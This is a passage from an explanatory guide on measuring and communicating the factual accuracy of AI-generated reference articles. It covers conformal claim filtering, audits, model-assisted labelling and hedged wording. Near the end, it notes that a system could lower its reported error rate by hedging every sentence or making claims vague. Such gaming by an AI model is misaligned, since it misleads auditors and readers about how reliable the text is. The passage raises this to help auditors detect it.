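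This argument does not depend on the quality of the scores, but poor scores make the filter delete more true claims. Suppose the operator had filtered the original 10,000 claims and scored each by the agreement among ten answers. The 160 stable errors would all have the maximum score. If they were spread at random, about 28% of the articles would contain at least one, so about 27 of the 99 calibration articles would need a threshold above the maximum score. The filter uses the 90th smallest threshold, which would be one of these, so it would delete every claim in every article. The guarantee would still hold, because an empty article contains no false claims.

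The source lookup leaves about 48 stable errors, in about 9% of the articles. Filtering with this score can then barely meet a target of 90%, and meeting a target of 95% would still require removing all the text from every article.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over responses, so articles on an easy subject might be free of errors 98% of the time and articles on a hard one only 60%. In a batch of 500 articles, about 50 could contain false claims, and each of those could contain any number of them.

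The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. With 99 responses per set, the share of clean articles varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so about one set in six leads to a share below 87%. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 responses and measured a standard deviation of about 9 points.

The guarantee does not cover any rewriting done after the filter. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtered answers are often incomplete and that a language model asked to repair them may add false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to join the remaining claims into readable text, and their simplest way of computing the thresholds assumes that this step neither adds nor removes a claim. An operator can check this by splitting the rewritten text into claims again and comparing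 them with the claims that passed the filter.

Someone who runs a large batch may care more about the share of false claims than about the share of perfect articles. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average share of false claims among those the filter keeps. This is harder than bounding the share of imperfect articles because a stricter threshold can raise the share of false claims. Suppose the filter keeps four claims in an article and one is false, so the share is 25%. If a higher threshold then removes two of the true claims, the share rises to 50%.

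Their method starts from the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it computes

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ + 1) ÷ (n + 1),

where s₁ to sₙ are the shares of false claims in the calibration responses. The added 1 treats the new response as if everything in it were false. The search stops before this average first exceeds α. With 99 responses and α = 0.05, the shares may add up to at most 4, so the measured average has to stay at or below about 4.0%. The proven bound is slightly looser than α. The extra amount grows if the share of false claims changes abruptly with the threshold, or if replacing one calibration response would move the threshold far.

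Prinster and colleagues tested the method on answers to medical questions. The share of false claims stayed at or below the target at every level they tried, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives they compared it with.

### How many true claims the filters delete

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how many of five further answers contained it. About a quarter of the biographies had no false claims before filtering, and raising that share to 80% required deleting about half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, removing about a tenth of the claims had a similar effect.

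Agreement scores did much worse on medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that a filter with a 90% target kept only 24% of the claims. They then trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the share to 39%.

They also let the target vary, so that the system keeps at least 70% of the claims in most answers and reports a lower probability where necessary. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter deleted almost all of its answer at a target of 90% but kept nearly all of it at 63%. Across all the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured frequencies well. A reader may well prefer a full answer with an accurate probability of 63% to an almost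 empty one with 90%, but this doesn't help an operator who needs 90%.

A filter can also delete a premise and leave the conclusion. If it removes the opening date of the Aldmere Bridge but keeps "It was therefore 88 years old", the reader can't check the age. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a graph that links each claim to the claims it depends on. At each threshold, the filter keeps a claim only if it and all the claims it depends on pass. A calibration response counts as safe only if every remaining claim is true and supported.

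On maths problems, 90% of the filtered solutions met this stricter standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims. Running the ordinary filter first and then deleting unsupported claims also gives coherent text, but it tends to overshoot the target, deleting more claims than necessary.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this method needs the true dependencies between claims, which may be unavailable. However, Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that the lower bound of 1 − α holds with any graph, so a poor graph mainly reduces the number of claims retained. The bound holds only if people judge the filtered solutions directly, because labels that assume the graph is correct inherit its mistakes. GPT-4o drew their graphs, but it had trouble with long solutions and produced nonsensical graphs for biographies. An operator who recorded dependencies while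 the system was writing already has a better graph than these.

Strict targets still make the graph filter discard many true claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that it removes up to 60% of them at high reliability levels. Some of the paper's results look worse. With a target of 97% on 202 maths problems, the filter kept an average of 0.73 claims per problem, out of an average of 7.3.

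A new score, trained on up to 30 features of each claim, including its place in the graph, raised the average to 1.76 claims, with the share of clean solutions within half a percentage point of the target. In one problem that shows where the gain came from, all 12 claims in the solution were right, but the solution used an uncommon method that the model seldom repeated in its other answers. The filter therefore deleted all 12 claims when it used the agreement score, but kept nine when it used the trained score. At targets of 98% and above, the filter kept nothing even with the trained score, because the calibration sets contained too few solutions with errors.

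| Filter | Text | Target | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | biographies by GPT-4 | 80% | about half of the claims |
| the same, tested by Cherian and colleagues | medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90% | 24% of the claims |
| Cherian and colleagues, trained score | the same | 90% | 39% of the claims |
| Cherian and colleagues, varying target | the same | 50% to 85% | at least 70% of the claims in most answers |
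| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | maths by GPT-4 | 90% | close to 80% of the claims |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues | maths by GPT-5-mini | 97% | 1.76 of 7.3 claims per problem |

The rows of the table differ partly because the methods were tested on different texts. About three quarters of GPT-4's maths answers contained no false claim before any filtering, so little needed to be filtered out. The table therefore can't be used to rank the methods, and an operator has to measure the loss on their own text.

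### Uneven results between subjects

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* how far a single threshold can miss its target for one subject. They had open models write 300 texts on each of eight subjects and calibrated a filter on all eight together, with a target of 80%. The table shows, for four of the subjects, the share of texts by Gemma 3 12B that contained no false claim after filtering.

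| Subject | One threshold | Adaptive threshold | Separate threshold for each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% |
| Average distance from 80%, all eight subjects | 6.5 points | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

The adaptive version uses a small network that reads the prompt and predicts how strict the filter should be. The software divides each claim's uncertainty score by the prediction, then calibrates one threshold on the adjusted scores. This evened out the differences between subjects, but with Gemma, both the adaptive and non-adaptive filters removed about 81% of the correct claims.

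Cherian and colleagues found the same unevenness in biographies, where a single threshold gave different error rates for people with popular Wikipedia pages and people with rarely viewed ones. They corrected this by calibrating for each group, which keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. They still had to allow up to three false claims per biography in the main test to keep a useful amount of text.

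Separate thresholds came closest to the target and are the simplest option for an operator who knows each article's subject, but every subject needs its own labels. Labeling 99 articles of 20 claims each would require 1,980 labels per subject, or about 400 hours of work at 12 minutes per claim, the pace of Peng and colleagues' annotators. Eight subjects would need 15,840 labels, more than the whole batch in the worked example.

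Both research groups avoided this expense by having language models label the claims. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label the claims in their medical answers, often with reference answers written by another model. Strictly, the guarantee then covers agreement with the model's labels, not truth. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements on 40 claims and found fairly good agreement, with an F1 score of 0.898. In most disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a correct claim as wrong.

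### A change of subject or model

The new responses stop being exchangeable with the old ones when the system's work changes. Suppose an operator calibrates one threshold on all eight of Rubashevskii and colleagues' subjects and then receives an order for 500 articles about artworks. The target allows 100 articles with a false claim, but if only the measured 65% were free of false claims, about 175 would contain one.

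Changing the model can do more damage because the same confidence score may correspond to a different error rate. If the old model gave its doubtful claims a confidence of 0.7 and the new one gives nearly every claim 0.95, a filter that deletes claims below 0.85 will delete almost nothing. A new claim splitter or a reworded confidence prompt can also shift the scores. If the system rewrites an article until enough of its claims pass the filter, this selection makes the published articles unrepresentative of the ones used for calibration.

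Prinster and colleagues partly correct for a change of model by reweighting the calibration responses. A response that the new model is three times as likely to write as the old one counts three times. To stop a few responses from dominating, the method also limits how far the new model's behaviour may depart from the old one's. The operator must be able to compute the probability of a whole response under both models, which closed models often don't allow, and the mix of prompts must stay the same. The researchers tested this part of their work on choosing training data and designing artificial sequences, not on articles. For most operators, labelling a new calibration set is more realistic.

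### Auditing a random sample

A random audit samples the batch in question, so it doesn't need the assumption about future text. In the example batch, the operator draws 300 of the 9,182 claims at random, and auditors check all 300. They find two false claims, so the estimated error rate is 2/300, or 0.7%.

The sample contained only two false claims, and another could easily have contained none or five, so the operator also reports an upper bound, the highest error rate that the result does not rule out at a chosen confidence level. If the true rate were 2.1%, a sample of 300 would contain two or fewer false claims only about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 2.1%, or some 190 false claims in the batch. Bounds calculated this way are at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples.

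If the auditors find no errors in 300 claims, the bound is about 1.0%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%. When a sample contains no errors, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

| Claims audited | False claims found | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 1,200 | 8 | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Auditing 300 claims at 12 minutes each takes 60 hours, and auditing 1,200 takes 240. An operator who has promised readers an error rate below 1% should plan to audit at least 1,200, because even with the batch's true error rate of 0.7%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 13% of the time.

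The operator has to fix the sample size and the rules before the audit begins. Someone who kept drawing new samples of 300 until one was clean would need about eight attempts on average, and the 1.0% bound would be invalid. Auditors also can't replace a difficult claim with an easier one. If they can't determine whether three of the 300 claims are true, the cautious choice is to count those as false along with the two errors, which raises the bound to about 3.5%.

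### Sampling more where errors are likely or harmful

An audit can use stratified sampling, which means sampling doubtful claims more heavily and then reweighting the results, as can be done with a labelled test set. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,182 claims have low confidence.

| Group | Claims | Audited | False claims found | Claims that each audited one represents | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
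| low confidence | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| high confidence | 8,182 | 200 | 1 | 41 | 41 |
| total | 9,182 | 300 | 5 | | 81 |

The estimated error rate is 81/9,182, or 0.9%. Dividing the five errors by 300 without the weights would give 1.7%. The weights also make the estimate sensitive to single claims. If the auditors had missed the one error in the high-confidence group, the estimate would have fallen to 0.4%.

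The simple formula for the upper bound no longer applies. A safe alternative is to calculate a 97.5% upper bound for each group, so that the chance that either bound fails is at most 5%. The bounds are 9.9% for the low-confidence group and 2.8% for the other. Together they limit the total to about 324 false claims, or 3.5% of the batch, which is a weaker bound than the simple sample gave. This design suits an operator who wants to find and remove errors, or who wants a firm figure for the error rate among the low-confidence claims.

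The harm an error could cause is often a better reason than low confidence to sample a group of claims heavily. If 150 of the claims state doses of medicines, the auditors can check all 150, which leaves no sampling uncertainty for that group. The operator should then report the group's error rate separately, because a few wrong doses would hardly change the average for the batch.

### Adding model labels to human ones

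A model judge can label every claim in the batch for a few dollars, but its labels contain errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to measure and subtract those errors:

estimate = share of the whole batch that the model marks false + (share of the sample that people mark false − share of the sample that the model marks false)

Suppose a judge flags 80% of false claims and 1% of true ones. In the original batch of 10,000 claims, it flags 416, or 4.16%. People then label a random 300 and find 12 false claims. The judge flags 10 of those 12 and three true claims, 13 in all. The correction is (12 − 13)/300, or −0.33 percentage points, which lowers the estimated error rate from 4.16% to 3.83%.

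Using the judge reduces the sampling error, because only the disagreement between people and the judge now varies from sample to sample. They disagree on five of the 300 claims, while 12 of the 300 are false. The standard error falls from 1.1 percentage points with human labels alone to 0.7, about what 690 human labels would give without the judge.

The same judge makes the estimate less precise once the batch is cleaner. After the source lookup, only about two claims in a random 300 are false, but the judge would still flag about three true ones. Adding the judge raises the standard error from 0.47 points, with human labels alone, to 0.61. A variant of the method multiplies both of the model's shares by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of about 0.35 would lower the standard error to 0.40, but a sample with two errors is too small to choose the weight reliably. Prediction-powered inference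 is therefore most useful for early drafts and error-prone subjects, where the judge makes fewer mistakes than the writer.

The human-labelled sample must be random and must not have been used to tune the judge. If the labellers make mistakes, the correction carries those mistakes into the estimate.

### How an audit can mislead

All these bounds hold only if auditors recognise every false claim they examine. Auditors who read the article first may trust its argument, so they should see each claim on its own. If auditors notice only 70% of the false claims they examine, the 2.1% bound becomes 2.1%/0.7, or 3.0%.

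The operator can estimate how much auditors miss by planting known false claims in the sample. If the auditors catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is about 70%, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Auditors also need a common standard. *SoK* points out that professional fact-checkers use rating scales that can't be translated into one another, including one that ends in "uncheckable". The operator should define "false" before the audit and have auditors note what evidence would have changed each verdict. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in labels by crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) that they labelled the data themselves.

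Errors are harder to deal with when the reference source makes the same mistake as the article. The source lookup missed the 62 false claims left in the worked batch, often because the source was wrong too. If auditors used the same search engine and accepted the same pages, they might find no errors in 300 claims and report a bound of 1.0%, but they would have shown only that the lookup is repeatable. Auditors should use sources that the checks didn't, such as archives, original documents or an expert.

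When auditors sample whole articles to save time, they are more likely to miss errors that cluster in a few articles. Sixteen articles contain about 294 of the remaining claims but count as only 16 independent draws. Finding no errors in them is compatible with errors in up to 17% of all articles. If 17% of articles had four false claims each, 3.7% of the claims in the batch would be false, compared with the upper bound of 1.0% from a clean sample of 300 separate claims.

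Drawing claims one by one from the whole batch avoids this problem, but the result doesn't show how many articles contain an error. The 62 false claims could be spread over 62 articles or concentrated in four. To support a statement that no more than 5% of the articles contain a false claim, auditors would have to check every claim in about 60 randomly chosen articles (about 1,100 claims) and find no false ones.

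## Telling readers how uncertain a claim is

An audit can show that about 0.7% of the claims in a batch are false, but someone who looks up when a bridge opened needs to know how much to trust that one date. The operator can tell them in the wording of the sentence or in something printed beside it.

In the earlier example, seven of ten sampled answers gave 1931 as the Aldmere Bridge's opening year, two gave 1937 and one gave 1929. Suppose that, on labelled claims, the share of samples giving an answer has matched how often such answers were right, and that the operator has found only one source, a local history website.

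### Six ways to write a doubtful sentence

The original sentence was "The Aldmere Bridge opened in 1931." The operator could replace it with any of these.

| Choice | New sentence | Useful to a reader who |
|---|---|---|
| number | There is a 70% chance that the Aldmere Bridge opened in 1931. | has to weigh the risk of a wrong date |
| hedge | The Aldmere Bridge probably opened in 1931. | wants the general picture |
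| less specific claim | The Aldmere Bridge opened in the 1930s. | needs only the period |
| alternatives with weights | The Aldmere Bridge opened in 1931 (70%), 1937 (20%) or 1929 (10%). | plans to look further |
| source | A local history website gives 1931 as the year the Aldmere Bridge opened. | can judge the website |
| no answer | This article gives no opening date for the Aldmere Bridge because its sources don't settle it. | would act on the date and lose by a mistake |

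A number is the most exact way to state uncertainty, but it can look more precise than the estimate behind it. For example, a share of seven answers out of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the operator should round such figures.

Naming the source changes what the sentence claims. "A local history website gives 1931" is true even if the bridge opened in 1937, so checking the sentence against the website wouldn't reveal the wrong date. The sentence also leaves out the operator's own estimate that the date has a 30% chance of being wrong. Adding "but this is uncertain" or the 30% estimate would tell readers about that doubt.

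Declining to answer needs careful wording too. "The opening date is unknown" is a new claim, which is false if the county archive holds the date. If the model is 70% confident of the year, declining also withholds a correct answer seven times out of ten, which is hard to justify when the reader is only curious.

### What readers understand by "likely"

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, meant odds of 65 to 35. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

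Hedges by language models cause similar disagreement. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had five people rate each of 10,000 hedged answers from four models for how confident it sounded, from 0 to 100. They identified the most careful raters and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of those raters' average for the same level of confidence. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings (26%) fell in that range, whereas about two thirds would have if everyone had rated like the careful group. Some of the paid raters were probably careless, so the true disagreement is smaller than this suggests, but many ordinary readers skim too.

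Some organisations fix the meaning of such words in advance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has one scale, and a directive for US intelligence analysts sets another. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a third scale, based on a review of how people interpret these words, to train language models. The table leaves out some intermediate terms.

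| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| top of the scale | virtually certain: 99–100% | almost certain: 95–99% | certain: 90–100% |
| very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| middle of the scale | about as likely as not: 33–66% | roughly even chance: 45–55% | possible: 40–55% |
| unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 20–30% |

A claim with an 85% probability is "likely" on the IPCC's scale and "very likely" on the American one. The third scale has a worse problem for reference articles, because if a system wrote "certain" beside 1,000 claims that each had a 92% chance of being true, about 80 of them would be false.

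Few readers will look up a scale, so the operator should print the range with the word, as in "very likely (80–95%)".

### High probability on thin evidence

The IPCC and the US directive both separate the probability of a claim from the quality of the evidence for it. The IPCC combines ratings of evidence and expert agreement into a confidence level from very low to very high. American analysts can also state a confidence level, but under the directive they should not put it in the same sentence as a probability. Confidence here describes the basis for a judgement, whereas in a dependency record it is the probability that a claim is true.

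Two claims can both have a probability of 90% but rest on very different evidence. Suppose nine out of ten steel bridges in the county were originally green. Someone who knows nothing else about the Aldmere Bridge can give a 90% probability that it was green, but a single old photograph could settle the question either way. Now suppose that ten of 12 documents agree on when the bridge closed, and historians have already argued over the other two. The probability that this date is correct may also be 90%, but one more document would hardly change it.

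Readers can use the difference to decide whether to keep looking. An hour in the archive could be worthwhile for the colour. A note such as "based on other bridges in the county, with no record of this one" conveys this better than a second rating would.

Current models are much worse at describing the amount of evidence than at describing probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and asked them to choose two descriptions from fixed lists. The first described the likelihood of the event, with seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the second described the uncertainty of the prediction.

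They drew the estimates from distributions, choosing the peak and the weight of evidence for each. At a peak of 85%, for example, evidence equivalent to 50 observations gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and evidence equivalent to 950 gives about 1. They repeated each test ten times in six settings, including floods and restaurant tips.

GPT-5.4 gave the same descriptions on every repeat. For likelihood, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching stronger terms to higher probabilities, and its terms differed by an average of only 8 points from reference values based partly on the IPCC's scale. For uncertainty, it scored 0.37, and no other model exceeded 0.40. Giving the models the peak and the weight of evidence directly did not help.

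The uncertainty test may be too harsh because it lowers a model's score for terms the model never uses. Even the weakest evidence in the test gives a standard deviation of at most 7 points, so a model that never wrote "completely uncertain" was arguably right. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead compared the terms with the variance of each distribution, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

An operator who already has a calibrated probability doesn't need a model to put it into words. Software can look up the word in a fixed table, which always gives the same word for the same probability, at no extra cost.

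### Wording that matches the model's own confidence

Faithful wording means that the strength of a hedge matches the model's own confidence, which is usually measured by how often its sampled answers agree. If seven out of ten answers give 1931, the faithful wording is "probably 1931" rather than "definitely 1931".

Faithful wording differs from calibration, which compares confidence with the truth. A model that answers 1931 ten times out of ten can faithfully write "certainly 1931" even if the bridge opened in 1937. All 160 stable errors in the original worked batch could have faithful wording.

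The usual score compares the model's confidence in each claim with the decisiveness of the wording, which is how certain it would sound to a reader. Both range from 0 to 1.

faithfulness of an answer = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose an answer makes one claim with decisiveness 1 and confidence 0.7, and another with 0.5 for both. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15, so the answer scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. To score a model, researchers sort its answers into ten groups by confidence, average the scores within each group, and average the ten results. This keeps a model from scoring well just because its confidence is usually high and its wording is always decisive.

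A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 if its answers fill all ten groups evenly. Constant hedging scores higher, although Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the result of any wording unrelated to confidence. A model that wrote "possibly" (decisiveness 0.5) in every sentence would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore doesn't prove that a model hedges the right claims.

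*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and they often sounded almost fully certain when their answers varied widely. Simple instructions to express uncertainty, with the best one chosen for each set of questions, raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. The wording of the instruction made little difference.

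Liu and colleagues also report that methods for improving calibration can harm faithfulness. On one set of trivia questions, two such methods cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. Scores that low are hard to interpret, because the score can't fall below 0.25 when answers fill all ten groups. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, raised the score in eight of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five, so accurate confidence and faithful wording don't seem to conflict in general.

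One method needs no training and can be used with closed models. A model writes instructions that tell another model to reflect on how sure it is before answering, and the operator puts the chosen instruction in the system prompt. The method improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty in 83% of comparisons.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method of Eikema and colleagues, changes the model instead.

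1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. For each answer, software calculates the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
3. A second model adds the hedge for that share, such as "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
4. The original model learns from its own answers with the hedges added.

The method teaches a model only how sure to sound, so nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong. Faithfulness on new trivia questions rose from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo2 13B, an open model, compared with only 0.58 for a prompt asking for hedges. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across three sets of questions.

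The result of 0.78 is only slightly above what a model could score by always saying "possibly". The tuned model does vary its hedges, however. It used "very likely" when naming one film's director and wrote of another film, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us". The second sentence is faithful but nearly useless, because a reader who asked who directed the film gets the name of someone who probably didn't. Below about 50% confidence, listing the alternatives or giving no answer is better.

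To test whether hedges match the truth, Tao and colleagues trained a small model to estimate how confident hedged sentences sound to people, then compared those estimates with whether the answers were right. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| How the model expressed confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| its usual wording | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
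| wording after an instruction to hedge | 0.21 to 0.34 | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| a stated number | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.74 to 0.81 |

After the instruction, the words were better calibrated than the numbers on two of the three sets but were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. So an operator who can get numbers should use them to choose what to check, even if readers see only words.

An operator can also run the converter on a finished article to flag any sentence that sounds much surer than the confidence in its dependency record. The converter's ratings were typically about 7 points from the human average, compared with 14 for GPT-5, although the test included only sentences on which several raters roughly agreed.

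### Listing the alternatives

A list of possible answers gives readers more information than a single hedged answer, but asking a model for such a list doesn't work well. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe the range of answers they would give if asked the same question repeatedly.

SelfReflect hides a word in a new answer from the model and has a judge model predict it twice, once given 50 sampled answers and once given only the summary being tested. The score measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are, so a lower score means the summary represents the samples better. Complete summaries scored better than slightly incomplete versions of them 94% of the time.

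The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5 72B, multiplied by 1,000.

| What the reader gets | Score |
|---|---|
| a single answer | 91 |
| the model's list of possible answers | 94 |
| the same list after step-by-step reasoning | 96 |
| a summary of ten sampled answers | 85 |
| a summary of 20 sampled answers | 84 |

Asking for a list scored slightly worse than giving one answer. In 36% of the questions, the list made after reasoning included alternatives even though the sampled answers all agreed. Models trained to reason did no better at this. The differences in score have no direct meaning for a reader, but Kirchhof and colleagues also measured how often the true answer was included. A summary of samples contained it in 76% of cases, compared with 71% for a single answer.

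The operator should therefore take the alternatives and their weights from answers the model gave. The summaries were about twice as long as single answers, so listing alternatives makes more sense for a disputed date than for every detail in a biography.

### Making a claim less specific

If a precise claim is doubtful, a vaguer one may still be reliable. Methods based on this idea use a series of increasingly vague versions of the claim, each implied by the one before it.

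| Version | Sampled answers that fit |
|---|---|
| The Aldmere Bridge opened in 1931. | 7 of 10 |
| It opened in the 1930s. | 9 of 10 |
| It opened between the two world wars. | 10 of 10 |

The system publishes the most specific version whose score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, it would write "in the 1930s".

Conformal filtering normally deletes doubtful claims, but it can also set this threshold from labelled responses. The proof still holds because a true claim stays true when it becomes less specific, so raising the threshold never introduces an error. The filter then deletes a claim only when even its vaguest version does not meet the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto described their filter as a way to back off to less specific text.

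Making a claim less specific helps most when the model can get an answer roughly but not exactly right. If it is guessing a birthday, for example, giving only the year might help. This doesn't help when the model repeats the same error, because ten identical wrong answers give the exact version a perfect score.

A system can also misuse the method by being vague everywhere. Claims like "The Aldmere Bridge opened in the twentieth century" would almost never be wrong, but few readers would learn anything from them. Any reported error rate should therefore come with a measure of precision, such as the average width of the date ranges.

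Making one claim vaguer affects the claims that depend on it. If the article gives the bridge's opening date only as the 1930s, it can no longer give the bridge's age at the 2019 closure as 88, only as 79 to 89. It also no longer follows that the bridge is older than the Eastgate Bridge of 1934. The system has to use the dependency record to find and change both sentences.

### What readers do with warnings

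All this work helps only if readers respond to it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151.

In the interviews, people disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had double-checked its work. Several switched between meanings within a single interview. An operator who shows a confidence percentage should therefore say what it measures, as in "70% chance that this date is right".

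In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and role-play. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer, while looking for more information online was the most common.

In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of an answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of five indicators or none. Four of the indicators expressed high or low confidence, whether or not the answer was right.

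People rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated answers marked with high confidence at 3.77 and those marked with low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The confidence labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right, but they affected the ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. One wrong answer gave a maximum daily dose of 7,400 milligrams, about three times the correct maximum.

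The indicators stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right, which is unsurprising because people don't need a warning about an answer they know is wrong. The small effect beforehand is more worrying for anyone who relies on labels. Trust was also lower with percentages than with verbal labels, but each group mixed high and low ratings, so this doesn't show that percentages are a worse format.

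The experiment measured people's impressions, not their decisions. Each person saw only one answer, whereas people who use a system for weeks might learn whether its labels are reliable.

Stating uncertainty in the text may affect readers more than stating it in a label underneath. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were right. People overestimated the accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

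Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and the strength of its opening hedge. When the hedge matched the model's confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The questions were chosen to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People may overestimate accuracy less on easier questions, but the effect of length is a reason to keep the explanation of a doubtful claim short.

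Readers may also lose their own sense of doubt when a system gives any answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

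In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time and those with AI 9.2%, while ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026) reports that confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones made people more cautious, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

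Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the AI got wrong, so the fall in accuracy can't be generalised to ordinary use. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. The fall in "I don't know" answers still matters because a reader who might have admitted ignorance may accept a doubtful date once they see it in an article. This is a reason to leave out answers that could cause harm rather than print them with a warning.

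### How much to hedge

These results might support hedging more, though extra hedges can also lead readers to reject right answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer had this effect, while also making people rely less on wrong answers.

Suppose 1,000 of the worked batch's 9,182 remaining claims have low confidence and 40 of those are false, as the stratified audit estimated. If the system writes "probably" in all 1,000, readers will see 24 hedged true claims for every hedged false one and will soon learn to ignore the word. "Probably" also understates how likely these claims are to be true, because 96% of them are true and many readers take the word to mean a much lower probability. The 22 false claims outside this group would still have no hedge.

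A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is even weaker, because it attaches the same warning to all 9,182 claims and so can't help readers find the 62 false ones. Readers learn more from a measured figure, such as "We checked 300 randomly chosen claims from these articles and found two errors." But that figure describes the whole batch, so any doubtful claim still needs its own wording to show the doubt.

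One reasonable policy sets the wording by calibrated confidence and by the harm an error could do.

| Confidence | Ordinary claim | Claim where an error could hurt someone |
|---|---|---|
| above 95% | plain statement | plain statement with the source passage beside it |
| 80% to 95% | "very likely", with the range | further checks before publication |
| 50% to 80% | less specific claim, or alternatives with weights | no answer, with the reason |
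| below 50% | no answer | no answer, with the reason |

The operator has to judge where to set the limits, and should set them lower for a pub quiz than for a drug guide. The page should show the source passage, because readers often don't follow links, and the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred to see the exact words that support a claim.

Hedges can also hide errors from auditors. "The Aldmere Bridge may have opened in 1931" is hard to call false whatever the true date is, so a system could lower its reported error rate just by adding "may" to every sentence. Auditors should judge the claim with the hedge removed and compare the result with the stored confidence.

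## Correcting errors after publication

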